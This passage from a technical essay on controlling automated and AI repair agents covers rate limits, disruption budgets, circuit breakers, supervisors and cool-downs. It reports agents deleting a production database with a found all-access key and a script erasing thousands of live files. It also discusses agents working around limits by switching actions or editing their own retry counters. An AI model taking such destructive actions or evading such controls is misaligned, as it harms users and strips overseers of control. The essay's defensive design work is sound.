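Counting removals by service solves the shared-pool problem, because the 100 servers share one bucket and every removal draws on it, whoever requests it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require both scopes at Google. Agent-specific limits guard against runaway loops, while a gateway checks spare capacity and enforces global rate limits for people and agents alike. They argue that no tool should be able to take down production on its own, regardless of who calls it. They publish no figures for these limits, so other operators cannot copy the settings or judge how strict they are.

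Regions need a separate limit because each provides spare capacity for the others. When an agent drains a region, its traffic moves to the remaining regions. An agent for the payments service might drain one region while an agent for the search service drains another, and each change would look safe within its own service. If the two services share databases or network links, their combined traffic could overload the regions that remain. A cap of one drained region at a time across all services would prevent this.

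A limit per action type lets an operator allow many restarts but few configuration edits. Used alone, such limits can easily let an AI agent make too many changes to one service. If they allow five restarts, five drains and five rollbacks an hour, an agent that changes its diagnosis can make 15 changes to the same service in that hour, and all of them may reduce the service's capacity.

A fleet-wide limit caps the total number of changes when many agents misread the same signal at once, but it lets one unstable service use up the whole allowance. If the limit is 20 automated changes an hour and one service uses all 20, an unrelated outage will get no automated repair until more changes are allowed. Reserving part of the allowance for each service reduces this problem but leaves a smaller shared pool.

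Operators can apply several of these limits to one change, so that it goes ahead only if every relevant bucket has a token. The limiter then has to take a token from all the buckets or from none. If it took the agent's token first and then found the region's bucket empty, refused requests would use up the agent's allowance without changing anything. Agents also have to share the counters, which is one reason to keep the counters outside the agents.

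#### Charging more for riskier changes

If a limiter counts every change equally, restarting a single server uses as much of the limit as an edit that reaches all 100. A limiter can instead require more tokens for riskier changes. Suppose that removing one server takes one token, restarting a batch of four takes four, and editing the configuration file that every server reads takes 100. The bound b + r·t then applies to the total number of tokens used. An agent whose bucket holds at most five tokens can never make the configuration edit on its own, however long it waits, so the request has to go to a person. The bucket size therefore also limits the blast radius of any one unapproved change.

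It is hard to decide how much each change should count against the limit. A dry run, which reports what a change would do without doing it, can show how many servers the change would affect, and Google requires dry-run support in every system meant for its agents. But the risk also depends on what those servers do. Restarting a server that holds the only copy of a database is riskier than restarting one of a hundred web servers. A change should also count for more if it is harder to undo.

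Changes that restore capacity should use few or no tokens. Otherwise, an agent that has used its last token to remove good servers could not put them back. A rollback that restarts servers in batches should instead use a number of tokens based on the batch size.

### Kubernetes disruption budgets

Kubernetes has a built-in way to enforce minimum capacity, the pod disruption budget. A pod is a running copy of an application, and a node is a machine that hosts pods. An application's owner sets how many of its pods must stay available. To move pods off a node, a program sends an eviction request for each pod instead of deleting it, and Kubernetes checks the request against the budget. If an application should have five pods and its budget requires four, Kubernetes will evict only one at a time.

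*Disruptions*, a page in the official Kubernetes documentation, gives an example with a three-node cluster. One application has a pod on each node, and its disruption budget requires at least two of the three to be available. An administrator drains the first node to restart it with a new kernel. Kubernetes evicts its pod and starts a replacement on the second node. If the administrator immediately tries to drain another node, the command blocks, because only two pods are available until the replacement is ready.

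Once the replacement pod is ready, the administrator drains the second node, which now holds two of the three pods. Kubernetes evicts one and refuses to evict the other. It then tries to start another replacement, but the cluster has no room. The drain stays blocked until somebody adds a node. The pace of evictions in this example depends on how quickly pods shut down and start and how much spare room the cluster has, not on a rate that somebody set. Evictions therefore stop on their own when Kubernetes can't start replacements.

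Kubernetes distinguishes voluntary disruptions, such as a drain, from involuntary ones, such as a hardware failure. A budget cannot prevent a hardware failure, but the lost pod counts against the budget. If one of the three pods crashes, Kubernetes refuses all evictions from that application until the pod is back. An automated repair can therefore evict fewer pods during a fault than when the application is healthy, as an operator would want.

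An AI agent could bypass this protection without intending harm, because budgets apply only to eviction requests. According to the Kubernetes documentation, deleting a pod or a whole deployment (the object that manages an application's pods) bypasses the budget. Rolling upgrades, which replace an application's pods in turn, also follow their own settings, although the pods they take down count against the budget. In practice, the budget doesn't limit an agent that has permission to delete pods. To enforce the limit, the operator would have to withdraw that permission and allow only evictions.

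Budgets can also be out of date. Some operators let software adjust the budget whenever the number of pods changes. Kubernetes' *KEP-4563*, a proposal for a new eviction mechanism, notes that this adjustment lags slightly behind the scaling, and extra evictions can get through in between. Operators who avoid this by setting the budget's availability requirement very high may be unable to drain nodes at all.

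By default, a drain waits for an application's pods to become healthy, so a broken application can block maintenance indefinitely. Kubernetes therefore recommends the AlwaysAllow setting, which lets programs evict unhealthy pods regardless of the disruption budget. This is sensible for ordinary maintenance, but in a remediation loop it could remove the floor when the service needs it. If overload makes 82 good servers fail their health checks, the budget no longer protects any of them. A floor that counts all servers in service, healthy or not, avoids this problem but will sometimes keep a broken server in the pool.

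### Damage from a single change

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent removed the database and its backups with a single call to the hosting company, Railway (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The episode took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*).

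Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and treated deleting a storage volume as a step towards fixing it. It found an access key on the developer's machine that gave access to everything in the customer's account, and used it to send Railway the delete command. Because the key was valid, Railway's interface deleted the volume at once, as it would have done for any script.

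No limit on the number of changes would have prevented the deletion, because the agent made only one change and any token bucket that lets an agent act at all allows at least one. A weighted limiter could have required more tokens to delete a production volume than the bucket can hold, which amounts to forbidding the deletion without approval. Even that would have failed here unless the limiter stood between the key and the volume, because the agent called Railway's interface directly.

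Railway restored the data about two days after the deletion. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. But when the agent sent the command, neither it nor PocketOS had any way to undo the deletion. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its web dashboard for 48 hours before erasing them, but it did not do this for volumes deleted through its API.

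Railway has since closed that gap. According to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, volumes deleted through the API also stay recoverable for 48 hours. This addresses the case that rate limits cannot, by making an irreversible change reversible. Somebody still has to notice the loss within those two days, which is nearly certain for a live database but not for an archive that nobody opens for months.

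### One command, 55,550 deletions

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of his working files. The files were a live project on his own computer, not a production system. His post, which has since disappeared, is the only source for the case, so TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says the agent "allegedly" deleted them. Still, his numbers are detailed enough to show what a cap on deletions could and could not have done.

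The developer had asked the agent for 11 repairs to software that analyses stock-options data, and told it to work on copies. Ten went smoothly. For the last, the agent needed a fresh test copy and wrote a script to delete the old one. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the old copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another place on the disk, in this case the live files. The script's safeguard against following links did not cover this case, so the script followed the junctions and deleted what it found there.

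The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, or about 540 a second. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, only 7,332 of them belonged to the old test copy that the agent meant to delete. The script also destroyed the Git version history, which was stored on the same machine, and the developer had no copy elsewhere.

A limiter that counted the agent's commands would have counted only one. To bound this kind of loss, the limiter has to count a command's effects, here the number of files deleted. The S3 outage of 2017 also involved a single faulty command, and the harm depended on how many servers it removed.

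If the file system had refused all deletions after the first 8,000, the script would have stopped after about 15 seconds. It would have destroyed 668 live files if it had cleared the whole test copy first, or could have destroyed 8,000 if it had started with the live files. Either loss is far smaller than 48,218, but still enough to ruin a project if the wrong files are deleted first.

Setting the limit at 8,000 requires knowing that the job should delete about 7,300 files. A general cap for coding agents would probably be either too low for this job or too high to protect the developer. The agent could have counted the files first, but a count that followed the junctions, as the script did, would have returned 55,550 and made the deletion look correct. The expected number has to come from a source independent of the deletion program, such as a file count recorded when the old copy was made.

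### Refusing a change or making it wait

When a change exceeds the limit, the limiter can refuse it or queue it until a token is available. A queue is convenient for the agent, which only has to request the change once. But the agent chose the repair based on the fault at the time of the request, and the fault may have changed by the time the repair runs.

Suppose agents ask to restart 20 servers at minute 0, and the limiter has the same settings as before. Five restarts run at once and the other 15 wait, the last until minute 30. At minute 10, an engineer finds that a faulty release caused the trouble and rolls it back. Ten restarts have run by then, and the other ten will interrupt healthy servers over the next 20 minutes. A similarly delayed change, an outdated DNS plan, set off AWS's outage of October 2025.

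Giving each queued change an expiry time reduces the danger, as does checking just before the change runs that the condition behind it still exists. A script that restarts servers after failed health checks only has to repeat those checks, but an AI agent may have to repeat its whole diagnosis, because it may have relied on logs, timings and other changes that are no longer current. In that case, queuing the change has little advantage over rejecting it and telling the agent to reassess.

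Queues also make it harder for an agent to verify its changes. An agent that treats a queued change as already applied will see no improvement and may conclude that the diagnosis was wrong. It then requests a different change, and both eventually run. If an operator uses a queue, the agent needs a signal that its change is still waiting.

Refusing changes avoids stale repairs but can lead programs to retry. The Kubernetes command that drains a node retries each refused eviction periodically until it succeeds or reaches a time limit, which works well at a moderate pace. Choudhary (2019) reports in *Bug 1733708* that an ordinary controller, in a cluster running Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, continuously sent more than 400 eviction requests a second, all of which failed. The refusals kept the pods in place, but the server that issued them still had to process every request.

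Waiting longer after each refusal removes most of the load from repeated requests. If a token is two minutes away and an agent asks every second, it sends 120 useless requests. If it waits one second, then two, then four, and keeps doubling, it needs only seven tries. A token-bucket limiter can also calculate when the next token is due and include the time in its refusal, so an agent that waits until then needs only one retry. Not every agent will wait, so the operator also needs a separate limit on requests to protect the limiter itself.

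The agent also needs to know why a request was refused, because the right response depends on the reason. According to Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction*, the reply "429 Too Many Requests" can mean either that an eviction would break a disruption budget or that the caller is sending requests too fast. If the agent is sending requests too fast, it should slow down and try again. If the eviction would break the budget, the application has no capacity to spare, and an agent that simply waits and retries will evict another pod as soon as the budget allows.

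When a rate limit blocks a change, a script can only retry or give up, but an AI agent can also look for another way to reach the same goal. For example, an agent that can no longer restart the servers at a site might drain the site instead. If restarts and drains count against separate limits, the agent gets around the restart limit without breaking any rule. Counting both actions against a single limit for the service prevents this. An operator can also respond to repeated refusals by calling an engineer and blocking further changes to that service until the engineer has looked at it.

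## Circuit breakers for automated repair

Unlike a rate limiter, a circuit breaker depends on results: it blocks further changes when earlier ones have turned out badly.

### The software circuit breaker

Michael Nygard popularised the software circuit breaker in his book *Release It!*. Section 5.2, "Circuit Breaker", begins with the early days of household electricity, when people plugged too many appliances into one circuit and the wires sometimes got hot enough to start a fire. A breaker cuts the current before that happens.

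A software circuit breaker sits between a program and a service it calls over a network. These calls can fail or hang until they time out, and if many callers wait on an unresponsive service, they can run out of resources and fail too. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a breaker with three states. When the breaker is closed, like a closed electrical circuit, it lets calls through to the service and counts failures. When failures reach a threshold, five in the article's example, the breaker opens, and every call immediately returns an error without reaching the service. After a set wait, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. It closes if the trial succeeds; otherwise it returns to open and the wait restarts.

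In that example a single success resets the count to zero, so a service that fails every second call would never trip the breaker. A breaker that trips at a failure rate, such as 50 per cent, catches this case. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* instead counts the failures within a set period. According to the 2014 article, the threshold can also differ by type of error, for example ten for time-outs and three for failed connections, and errors that are a normal part of operation should not count.

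### Protecting a service from its repairer

A circuit breaker usually protects a caller from a failing service, though it also spares the service some load. A breaker on automated repair instead protects the service from the caller, which is the agent trying to repair it.

| State | Breaker on calls | Breaker on repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Calls go through; the breaker counts errors | The agent makes changes; the breaker counts bad results |
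| Open | Calls fail at once | The breaker refuses changes; the agent may still read data and propose repairs |
| Half-open | One trial call | One small, reversible change that somebody watches |

A circuit breaker for automated repair has to count failures by what happens to the service after each change. A failed call produces an error or a time-out within seconds, but a repair command can succeed without fixing the problem. For example, a server may restart as instructed while users still cannot pay. In the AWS outage of October 2025, the automation took load balancers out of service as designed, so a breaker that counted only failed commands would have stayed closed while capacity disappeared. The effect of a change on the service takes minutes to measure and sometimes cannot be measured clearly.

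Trial repairs are also more dangerous than trial calls, because they change a production system that is already in trouble, whereas a trial call to a broken service usually just results in one more error.

### Signals that can trip the breaker

The most direct signal is a failed verification, where the symptom persists after the change has had time to work. A program other than the agent should run the check, because an agent that misread the fault may also misread the result. At Google, the actuation gateway itself polls the infrastructure to check whether a repair succeeded, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. But verification covers only what the check measures, so an agent that fixes slow payments by moving their traffic onto the search service's servers would pass a check on payments even if search slowed down.

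Repeated repair of the same target suggests that the repair doesn't address the cause. *Configure a MachineHealthCheck* documents a limit on repeated repairs in Cluster API, a Kubernetes tool that manages the machines of a cluster. When a machine that runs the cluster's control software fails, the tool replaces it. If the replacement also fails, the tool counts the next replacement as a retry. An operator can cap the number of retries at, for example, five. Without a cap, the tool retries indefinitely. By default, a failure more than an hour after the previous repair counts as unrelated. If each replacement failed after 70 minutes, the tool would keep replacing machines and never reach the cap. An AI agent that varies its repairs can also avoid such a cap without intending to.

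A rise in user-facing errors after a change is the signal that matters most to the operator and the hardest to attribute. Suppose the share of failed payments rises from 5 to 8 per cent after an agent restarts some servers. The restarts may have caused the increase, or the original fault may have been spreading anyway. The breaker can compare the restarted servers with the others, but this method doesn't work when a configuration edit reaches every server or when two agents make changes within the same few minutes. Error rates also don't reflect damage that hasn't affected users yet, such as a deleted backup.

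A breaker can also open because too many machines appear unhealthy at once. Independent faults rarely affect half a fleet in the same minute, so the cause is more likely to be something the machines share or a fault in the monitoring. Replacing machines fixes neither. Cluster API can be set to stop all repairs when more than a given percentage of machines is unhealthy. With a limit of 40 per cent and 25 machines, repairs stop once eleven are unhealthy.

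In the earlier example of 100 servers, this rule would still allow the eighteenth removal, because 18 broken servers are below the 40 per cent limit. When the 82 good servers then fail their checks, the failing share passes the limit and removals stop. The service is slow, with 82 servers running, but it does not collapse. However, a fixed limit misses any fault that stays below it. If wrong data make 35 per cent of a fleet look dead, a 40 per cent breaker does not trip, and the repair program starts to remove healthy machines.

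All of these signals depend on current data. A breaker can check the time of the last measurement and open if it is too old, since an agent that acts on a ten-minute-old graph cannot tell what its last change did. This check doesn't catch data that are recent but wrong. For example, a crashed server sends no errors, so the count of reported errors may fall while the service gets worse. The check can also block needed repairs, because monitoring often depends on the system that has failed. When the monitoring stops, its data become too old and the breaker opens.

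Circuit breakers need a separate signal to detect an agent that keeps working without making progress, for example by rereading the same logs or alternating between two theories. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require circuit breakers on Google's agents to prevent runaway loops and excessive use of resources. Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a software package in public preview, has a breaker for each agent that trips when the agent exceeds a cost limit or uses up an error budget set for its own behaviour. Its documentation is promotional and is evidence only that such tools exist. A limit on steps or cost is easy to enforce, but it cannot distinguish a stuck agent from one that is working through a hard case. It also doesn't stop an agent that quickly carries out a wrong plan, because every step looks like progress.

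An operator can set the breaker to open on any one of these signals. This catches more bad repairs, but each added signal also causes more false alarms.

### Erlang/OTP supervisors

Automated repair had a kind of circuit breaker long before AI agents. Erlang, a programming language from the telecommunications company Ericsson, comes with a set of libraries called OTP. An Erlang program consists of many small processes, and a process called a supervisor restarts the ones that crash. Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour* explains when a supervisor stops restarting them.

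To stop a process from repeatedly dying for the same reason, the programmer sets a maximum number of restarts, called the intensity, and a period. If the number of restarts within the period exceeds the intensity, the supervisor terminates all its processes and then itself. The supervisor above it then either restarts it or terminates too, so a fault that local restarts don't fix moves up one level at a time. By default the intensity is one and the period is five seconds, so a second restart within five seconds triggers the shutdown.

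A supervisor counts restarts over a sliding window. When they exceed the limit, it stops trying and passes the problem on, whereas a rate limiter with the same window would delay or refuse the extra restart and carry on with later ones. The settings need care, because with an intensity of 10 and a period of one second, a process could restart ten times a second forever without exceeding the limit. Limits of five restarts in 30 seconds and one restart in six seconds both allow a sustained rate of one every six seconds, but only the first tolerates two restarts in quick succession. A long period can make the limit too strict. With five restarts an hour, one short burst uses up the allowance, and a single unrelated crash almost an hour later makes the supervisor give up.

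Restart limits multiply when supervisors are nested. If a supervisor allows ten restarts and the one above it also allows ten, a crashing process restarts 100 times before the top level stops restarting it. The Erlang/OTP documentation calls this "probably excessive" and suggests a limit of about three for the top level. The same thing can happen when an operator puts an AI agent on top of older automation. If the agent tries a repair three times, each attempt runs a script that tries three times, and each of the script's tries calls a tool that tries three times, the server may restart 27 times while the agent's breaker has counted three failures.

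A supervisor has no half-open state and doesn't measure harm to users. It detects only that a process has died too often, which is enough to handle crashes but misses the many wrong repairs that don't cause them.

### Kubernetes node eviction

Kubernetes has a circuit breaker that depends on the share of nodes that appear unhealthy. When a node becomes unreachable, Kubernetes waits five minutes by default and then evicts the node's pods so that they can start elsewhere. According to the *Nodes* page of the Kubernetes 1.35 documentation, the pace of eviction depends on the state of the node's availability zone, a part of the provider's infrastructure that can fail separately from the others.

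| Nodes that look unhealthy | Pace of evictions (default) |
|---|---|
| Less than 55% of the zone | One node every 10 seconds |
| 55% of the zone or more, in a cluster of more than 50 nodes | One node every 100 seconds |
| 55% of the zone or more, in a cluster of 50 nodes or fewer | None |
| The whole zone, while other zones still have healthy nodes | One node every 10 seconds |
| Every node in every zone | None |

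In a cluster with three zones of 40 nodes each, if 21 nodes in one zone look unhealthy, Kubernetes empties them in about three and a half minutes. If 23 nodes in that zone look unhealthy, it slows down and takes about 38 minutes. If all 40 do, it returns to the normal pace and takes less than seven minutes. If all 120 nodes in the cluster look unhealthy, it evicts nothing.

Kubernetes returns to the normal eviction pace when every node in a zone looks dead, because nodes are spread across zones so that work can be moved when a whole zone goes down. When every zone looks dead, it treats the cause as a broken connection between its own control software and the nodes and stops evicting pods, which would have nowhere to go anyway. These rules infer the cause from one number per zone, and they can be wrong. A single zone that has only lost its connection looks the same as one that has lost power,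 so Kubernetes will evict pods that may still be serving users.

This breaker resets automatically. When some nodes come back after a total outage, Kubernetes starts evicting pods from the ones that are still unhealthy. The slower eviction rate is also a useful alternative to a full stop, because some repair continues and engineers have ten times as long to notice a mistake.

### Slack's breaker in its build system

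Slack's *Slowing Down to Speed Up* describes why the company built circuit breakers into Checkpoint, the program that coordinates the building, testing and release of its software. Around 2020, requests to the company's internal development tools were growing by 10 per cent a month. When test jobs queued up, engineers requested the same jobs again, which made the queue longer. Adding machines to one service sometimes let through enough requests to break the next. The resulting incidents could occupy several teams for days, although customers did not notice them.

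Before Checkpoint sends out tests, it checks the health of the services they depend on. If a service shows too many errors, the breaker opens and Checkpoint defers the tests. Sometimes it discards them instead, for example when they check a version of code that an engineer has since replaced. Engineers get a message saying which breaker is open and why. When the service recovers, the deferred tests start.

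Slack reports that its internal tools, where cascading failures had been common, had none in the two years after the change. The company also altered its testing process during that time, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the breakers. Some engineers had feared that deferring tests would delay results, but the time to get results stayed steady because many of the deferred tests would have failed and needed another run.

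This design is closer to a repair breaker than the textbook one is. It sits in an intermediary that many jobs pass through, and it trips on the health of the service at risk rather than on a single caller's errors. Slack at first had an open breaker only post a warning, which let engineers see how often it would have acted before they allowed it to hold back any work. An operator of AI agents could introduce a breaker the same way.

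If Checkpoint cannot get the health data, it keeps the breaker closed and lets the work through. That is reasonable when the worst result is a failed test, but an operator has more reason to stop and ask a person when the work changes a production system.

Slack's breaker also closes by itself when the service recovers, without a half-open state. With a repair agent, recovery after the breaker opens is some evidence that the repairs were causing the problem. If they were, closing the breaker automatically lets the agent resume, the service gets worse, the breaker opens again, and the cycle can repeat for hours.

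### How often a breaker trips by mistake

Suppose a breaker opens when three of an agent's last five changes have failed. If each change fails with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that a given window of five trips the breaker is

P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five failures. For an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, q is 0.1 and P is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.9 per cent. For an agent that succeeds half the time, P is exactly 50 per cent.

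But the breaker checks a new window after every change, and each window shares four changes with the one before, so the average number of changes before it opens is a more useful figure.

| Success rate | Windows that trip the breaker | Average number of changes before it opens |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | about 1,600 |
| 90% | 0.9% | about 240 |
| 80% | 5.8% | about 44 |
| 70% | 16% | about 18 |
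| 50% | 50% | about 7 |

If an agent makes ten changes a day with a 90 per cent success rate, it would trip the breaker by bad luck about once every three and a half weeks. If its success rate drops to 50 per cent, the breaker would stop it within a day, after about seven changes. On these figures, a threshold of three failures in five changes separates good agents from bad ones fairly well.

The figures assume that repairs fail independently, which they don't during an incident. If an agent traces the incident to the wrong release, every repair based on that diagnosis is likely to fail. If a database is down, restarting any server that uses it will fail. If the metric that verifies repairs is broken, five good repairs in a row will look like failures.

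Suppose nine in ten windows fall in routine incidents, where the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and one in ten falls in a hard incident, where it succeeds only 45 per cent of the time. The agent's overall success rate is still 90 per cent, but the breaker now trips in about 6 per cent of windows, seven times as many as before, and 98 per cent of those trips occur in hard incidents. In the extreme case, where all five changes in a window succeed or fail together, the breaker trips in 10 per cent of windows.

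If an operator sets a breaker's threshold from the agent's average success rate, the breaker will therefore open far more often than the simple formula predicts. Most of these trips are correct, because the agent was failing more often than not in the hard incidents. The exception is when a broken metric reports a run of false failures, which trips the breaker however good the agent is. Raising the threshold only delays such a trip.

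### A half-open breaker for changes

A circuit breaker on calls lets an ordinary call through as a trial. For repairs, the trial should be one small, reversible change that somebody watches. An agent that wanted to restart 20 servers might restart one. Deleting a storage volume would not qualify, because it can't be undone. During the trial, the breaker refuses every other change to the service, including those from other agents, because otherwise nobody could tell which change caused the result.

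A change small enough to be safe may also be too small to show up in the service's overall figures. Restarting one server of 100 will barely change the error rate, so the check has to cover that server and whether the other 99 handled the load without it. The trial also has to resemble the intended repair, because a successful restart is little evidence that draining a whole site is safe.

One successful trial is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If results are independent, an agent that is right half the time passes three trials in a row only 12.5 per cent of the time, while an agent that is right nine times in ten does so 73 per cent of the time. After a serious trip, an operator might ask for three successful trials, each verified separately, before closing the breaker. This is slow during an incident, but people can make other repairs in the meantime.

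A breaker on calls becomes half-open when a timer runs out, because the failing service may have recovered by then. For repairs, waiting alone gives little reason to expect a better result, since it doesn't correct a misdiagnosis. It makes more sense to allow another attempt only after something relevant has changed, for example when the agent has new evidence for a different cause or lost capacity has returned.

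### Who may reset the breaker

*Circuit Breaker* recommends that operations staff be able to trip and reset breakers by hand, and that the software log every change of state. Existing repair systems differ in how much they leave to people. Kubernetes resumes evictions by itself. Microsoft's *Automatic instance repairs for Azure Virtual Machine Scale Sets* describes a stricter design for groups of virtual machines. Azure replaces unhealthy machines, but in groups of 20 or more it never replaces more than 5 per cent at once. If the replacements stay unhealthy after repeated repairs, Azure sets automatic repair to "Suspended" until the customer sets it back to "Running". Microsoft does not state how many failed repairs lead to a suspension. Customers can set up an alert for the suspension. Without one, they may not find out until a machine fails and is not replaced.

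When bad results trip an AI agent's breaker, a manual reset is appropriate because the agent's diagnosis may have been wrong, and the agent is poorly placed to judge that. The agent therefore must not have permission to reset its own breaker, and a rule in its instructions is not enough. This permission is easy to grant by accident. When Cluster API's retries run out, the documentation for version 1.7.1 recommends temporarily raising the limit to start again, but also gives the option of editing the retry count, which is stored in a note on the machine's record. An agent with general permission to edit machine records could change that count as part of a repair.

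Other automation can also undo the stop, as happened in the Reddit outage described in *Release It!* under "Force Multiplier". When people stop an agent, the stop has to be recorded where every program that could restart the agent will check for it.

If a breaker trips without anyone being harmed, for example because an agent exceeded its step limit, it may not need a person to reset it. The operator can let the breaker go to half-open automatically in these cases and require a manual reset only when the trip followed a rise in user errors.

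### What the system holds while the breaker is open

An open breaker can leave a system halfway through a repair. Suppose an agent plans to drain a site, restart its servers and bring the traffic back. If the breaker opens after the restart, the site is healthy but receives no traffic, and the other sites carry its load until somebody notices. Redshift clusters got stuck in a similar halfway state during the AWS outage.

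The breaker therefore needs a rule for unfinished repairs. Freezing everything is simple but leaves the drained site out of service. Undoing the steps is often better, but a rollback is also a change and can reduce capacity. A workable rule is to allow only the steps that restore capacity, such as returning a healthy site to service, and leave the rest to an engineer. This requires the agent's plan to list in advance the points where it is safe to stop.

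When a circuit breaker opens, the system should discard any queued repairs. Otherwise they would all start when the breaker closes, and the fault they were meant to fix may no longer exist. Slack can run its deferred tests later because a late test does no harm.

The breaker also has to keep its own record of which signal tripped it, when it tripped, and what the agent had changed by then. If this record exists only in the agent's memory, restarting the agent erases it and closes the breaker. The engineer who takes over needs the same information, so the breaker should send it with the alert.

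The agent can still read logs and propose repairs for a person to approve, which moves it from L3 on Google's scale back to L2. Google also has an emergency stop that a person can use if they want to stop every agent at once.

### When the breaker opens in the middle of a crisis

One objection to circuit breakers is that they may open when repair is most needed. In the example with hard and routine incidents, nearly all the trips came in the hard ones. A team that relies on the agent would then lose it during the most difficult incidents, and its engineers may have had little recent practice at doing the repairs themselves.

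This objection is strongest when a failed repair adds little time to the outage and does no damage. Suppose a successful repair saves 20 minutes of outage and the agent succeeds 45 per cent of the time. If a failed attempt adds ten minutes, each attempt saves 3.5 minutes on average, and stopping the agent makes the outage longer. If a failed attempt adds 20 minutes, each attempt lengthens the outage by two minutes on average, and the breaker should open. Giving harmless failures less weight than failures that did damage partly answers the objection.

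In the AWS outage, a properly working breaker could have stopped the harmful failovers well before engineers did. But while the breaker was open, customers would have had no automatic failover if a real failure had occurred.

When a breaker opens, handing the work to an engineer helps only if someone is awake and knows the system. This handover is the usual recommendation, and Google's agent does it when it gives up. At three in the morning, 15 minutes may pass before anyone starts reading the handover.

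After a circuit breaker stops a repair agent, a simpler script can take over, provided it does something different from what has just failed. If the agent has been restarting busy servers in the mistaken belief that they are broken, a script that restarts any server with a failed health check would keep restarting them. A script that turns away some traffic, or adds servers without removing any, can relieve an overload without a correct diagnosis. It will not fix every fault, but it can keep part of an overloaded service running until an engineer arrives. Engineers can also test it beforehand because it does the same thing every time.

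## Cool-down periods and timed pauses

A cool-down period makes an agent wait after each change so that the measurements it uses for its next decision have time to reflect that change. It works as a sliding window that allows one change per period. Operators set its length by how long the system takes to respond, rather than by how much damage they can accept, as they would for a rate limit.

### How long to wait

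Three delays separate a command from usable evidence about its effect. The actuation delay is the time until the change is in force. The settling time is how long the system then takes to become steady again. The measurement delay is the time until the monitoring data reflect that steady state. The pause has to cover all three:

cool-down ≥ actuation delay + settling time + measurement delay

Suppose a restarted server needs one minute to start and three more to refill its cache, and the agent reads a graph of five-minute averages. It takes nine minutes from the restart for the latest average to cover only the settled server. An agent that checks the graph at four minutes sees a mixture of the old fault, the restart and the slow start, and may conclude that the restart made things worse.

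The effect of measuring too soon after a change is easiest to calculate for server capacity. Suppose a service needs 100 servers and has 90. A program called a controller measures the shortage and orders servers to fill it, and it can act once a minute. New servers take seven minutes to show in the data: three to start, two to settle and two for the measurement. Until then, the data show the same shortage of ten, and the controller orders ten more servers each time it acts.

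| Cool-down | Minutes at which it orders | Servers ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 70 |
| 3 minutes | 0, 3, 6 | 30 |
| 6 minutes | 0, 6 | 20 |
| 7 minutes | 0 | 10 |

With a cool-down of c minutes, the controller orders 10 × ⌈7/c⌉ servers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A cool-down one minute too short doubles the order, while an extra minute only delays the next correction by a minute. When the delays are uncertain, it is therefore better to make the cool-down too long than too short.

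Sixty surplus servers waste money, but the controller can cause a worse problem if it also removes servers every minute and removals take seven minutes to appear in its data. It first detects a surplus at minute 8. By minute 10 it has ordered the removal of 60 servers, which would leave exactly the 100 the service needs. At minute 11 the data still show 140 servers, so it removes another 40. This will leave the service with 60 servers, 30 fewer than it had at the start, and the swings keep growing after that.

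A controller doesn't need a pause to avoid over-ordering servers if it counts the ones already on order. If it is ten servers short and ten are on the way, it orders no more. This works because each new server adds a known amount of capacity. An agent that rolls back a release cannot subtract the expected improvement in the same way, because the rollback may not help.

### The cool-down in AWS Auto Scaling

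Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling, AWS's service for adding and removing virtual machines, has a default cool-down of 300 seconds. According to AWS's *Scaling cooldowns for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*, the cool-down is meant to prevent the service from launching or terminating more machines in a group before the effects of the previous step are visible.

The cool-down starts when the last machine finishes launching or terminating, not when the service gives the order. The 300 seconds therefore don't have to cover the actuation delay, which is often the least predictable of the three. In the example above, a three-minute launch and a five-minute cool-down would put the next decision at minute 8, late enough for the data to be current. If launches slowed to ten minutes, the next decision would move to minute 15 without anyone changing the setting. An operator of repair agents can do the same by starting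 the cool-down when a separate check confirms that the change has taken effect.

The cool-down applies only to AWS's "simple" scaling policies, which add or remove a set number of machines when an alarm goes off. Scheduled changes go ahead during it, as do manual ones by default. AWS also replaces unhealthy machines without waiting for the cool-down to end. This is sensible when a single machine fails, but it means the cool-down does not slow the action most like an automated repair. If a misleading health check marked one machine after another as unhealthy, some other control would have to stop the replacements.

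AWS now advises against simple policies and cool-downs. It recommends target tracking, which adjusts the size of a group in proportion to a measured value, or step scaling, which makes larger changes for larger deviations. Both can add machines immediately. Instead of a cool-down, they give each new machine a warm-up period. AWS's *Set the default instance warmup for an Auto Scaling group* explains that the machine's data do not count in the group's averages during this period. These policies cannot remove any machines while new ones warm up. A warm-up leaves out only the misleading data, while a cool-down blocks every decision because some of the data are out of date. Cool-downs are still useful for AI agents, because few repairs affect the data as predictably as a new machine does.

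### The stabilization window in Kubernetes

The Kubernetes autoscaler changes the number of pods that run an application. Every 15 seconds, it multiplies the current number by the ratio of measured to desired load and rounds up. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes several ways the autoscaler avoids acting on incomplete data.

One autoscaler rule deals with pods that are still starting. Suppose four pods run at 90 per cent of their processor allowance and the target is 60. The autoscaler calculates 4 × 90/60 = 6 and starts two more. When it checks again 15 seconds later, it counts the two new pods as using nothing, so the average over six is exactly 60 per cent and it adds no more. If it averaged only the four working pods, it would find 90 per cent again, calculate 6 × 90/60 = 9, and start three pods it didn't need.

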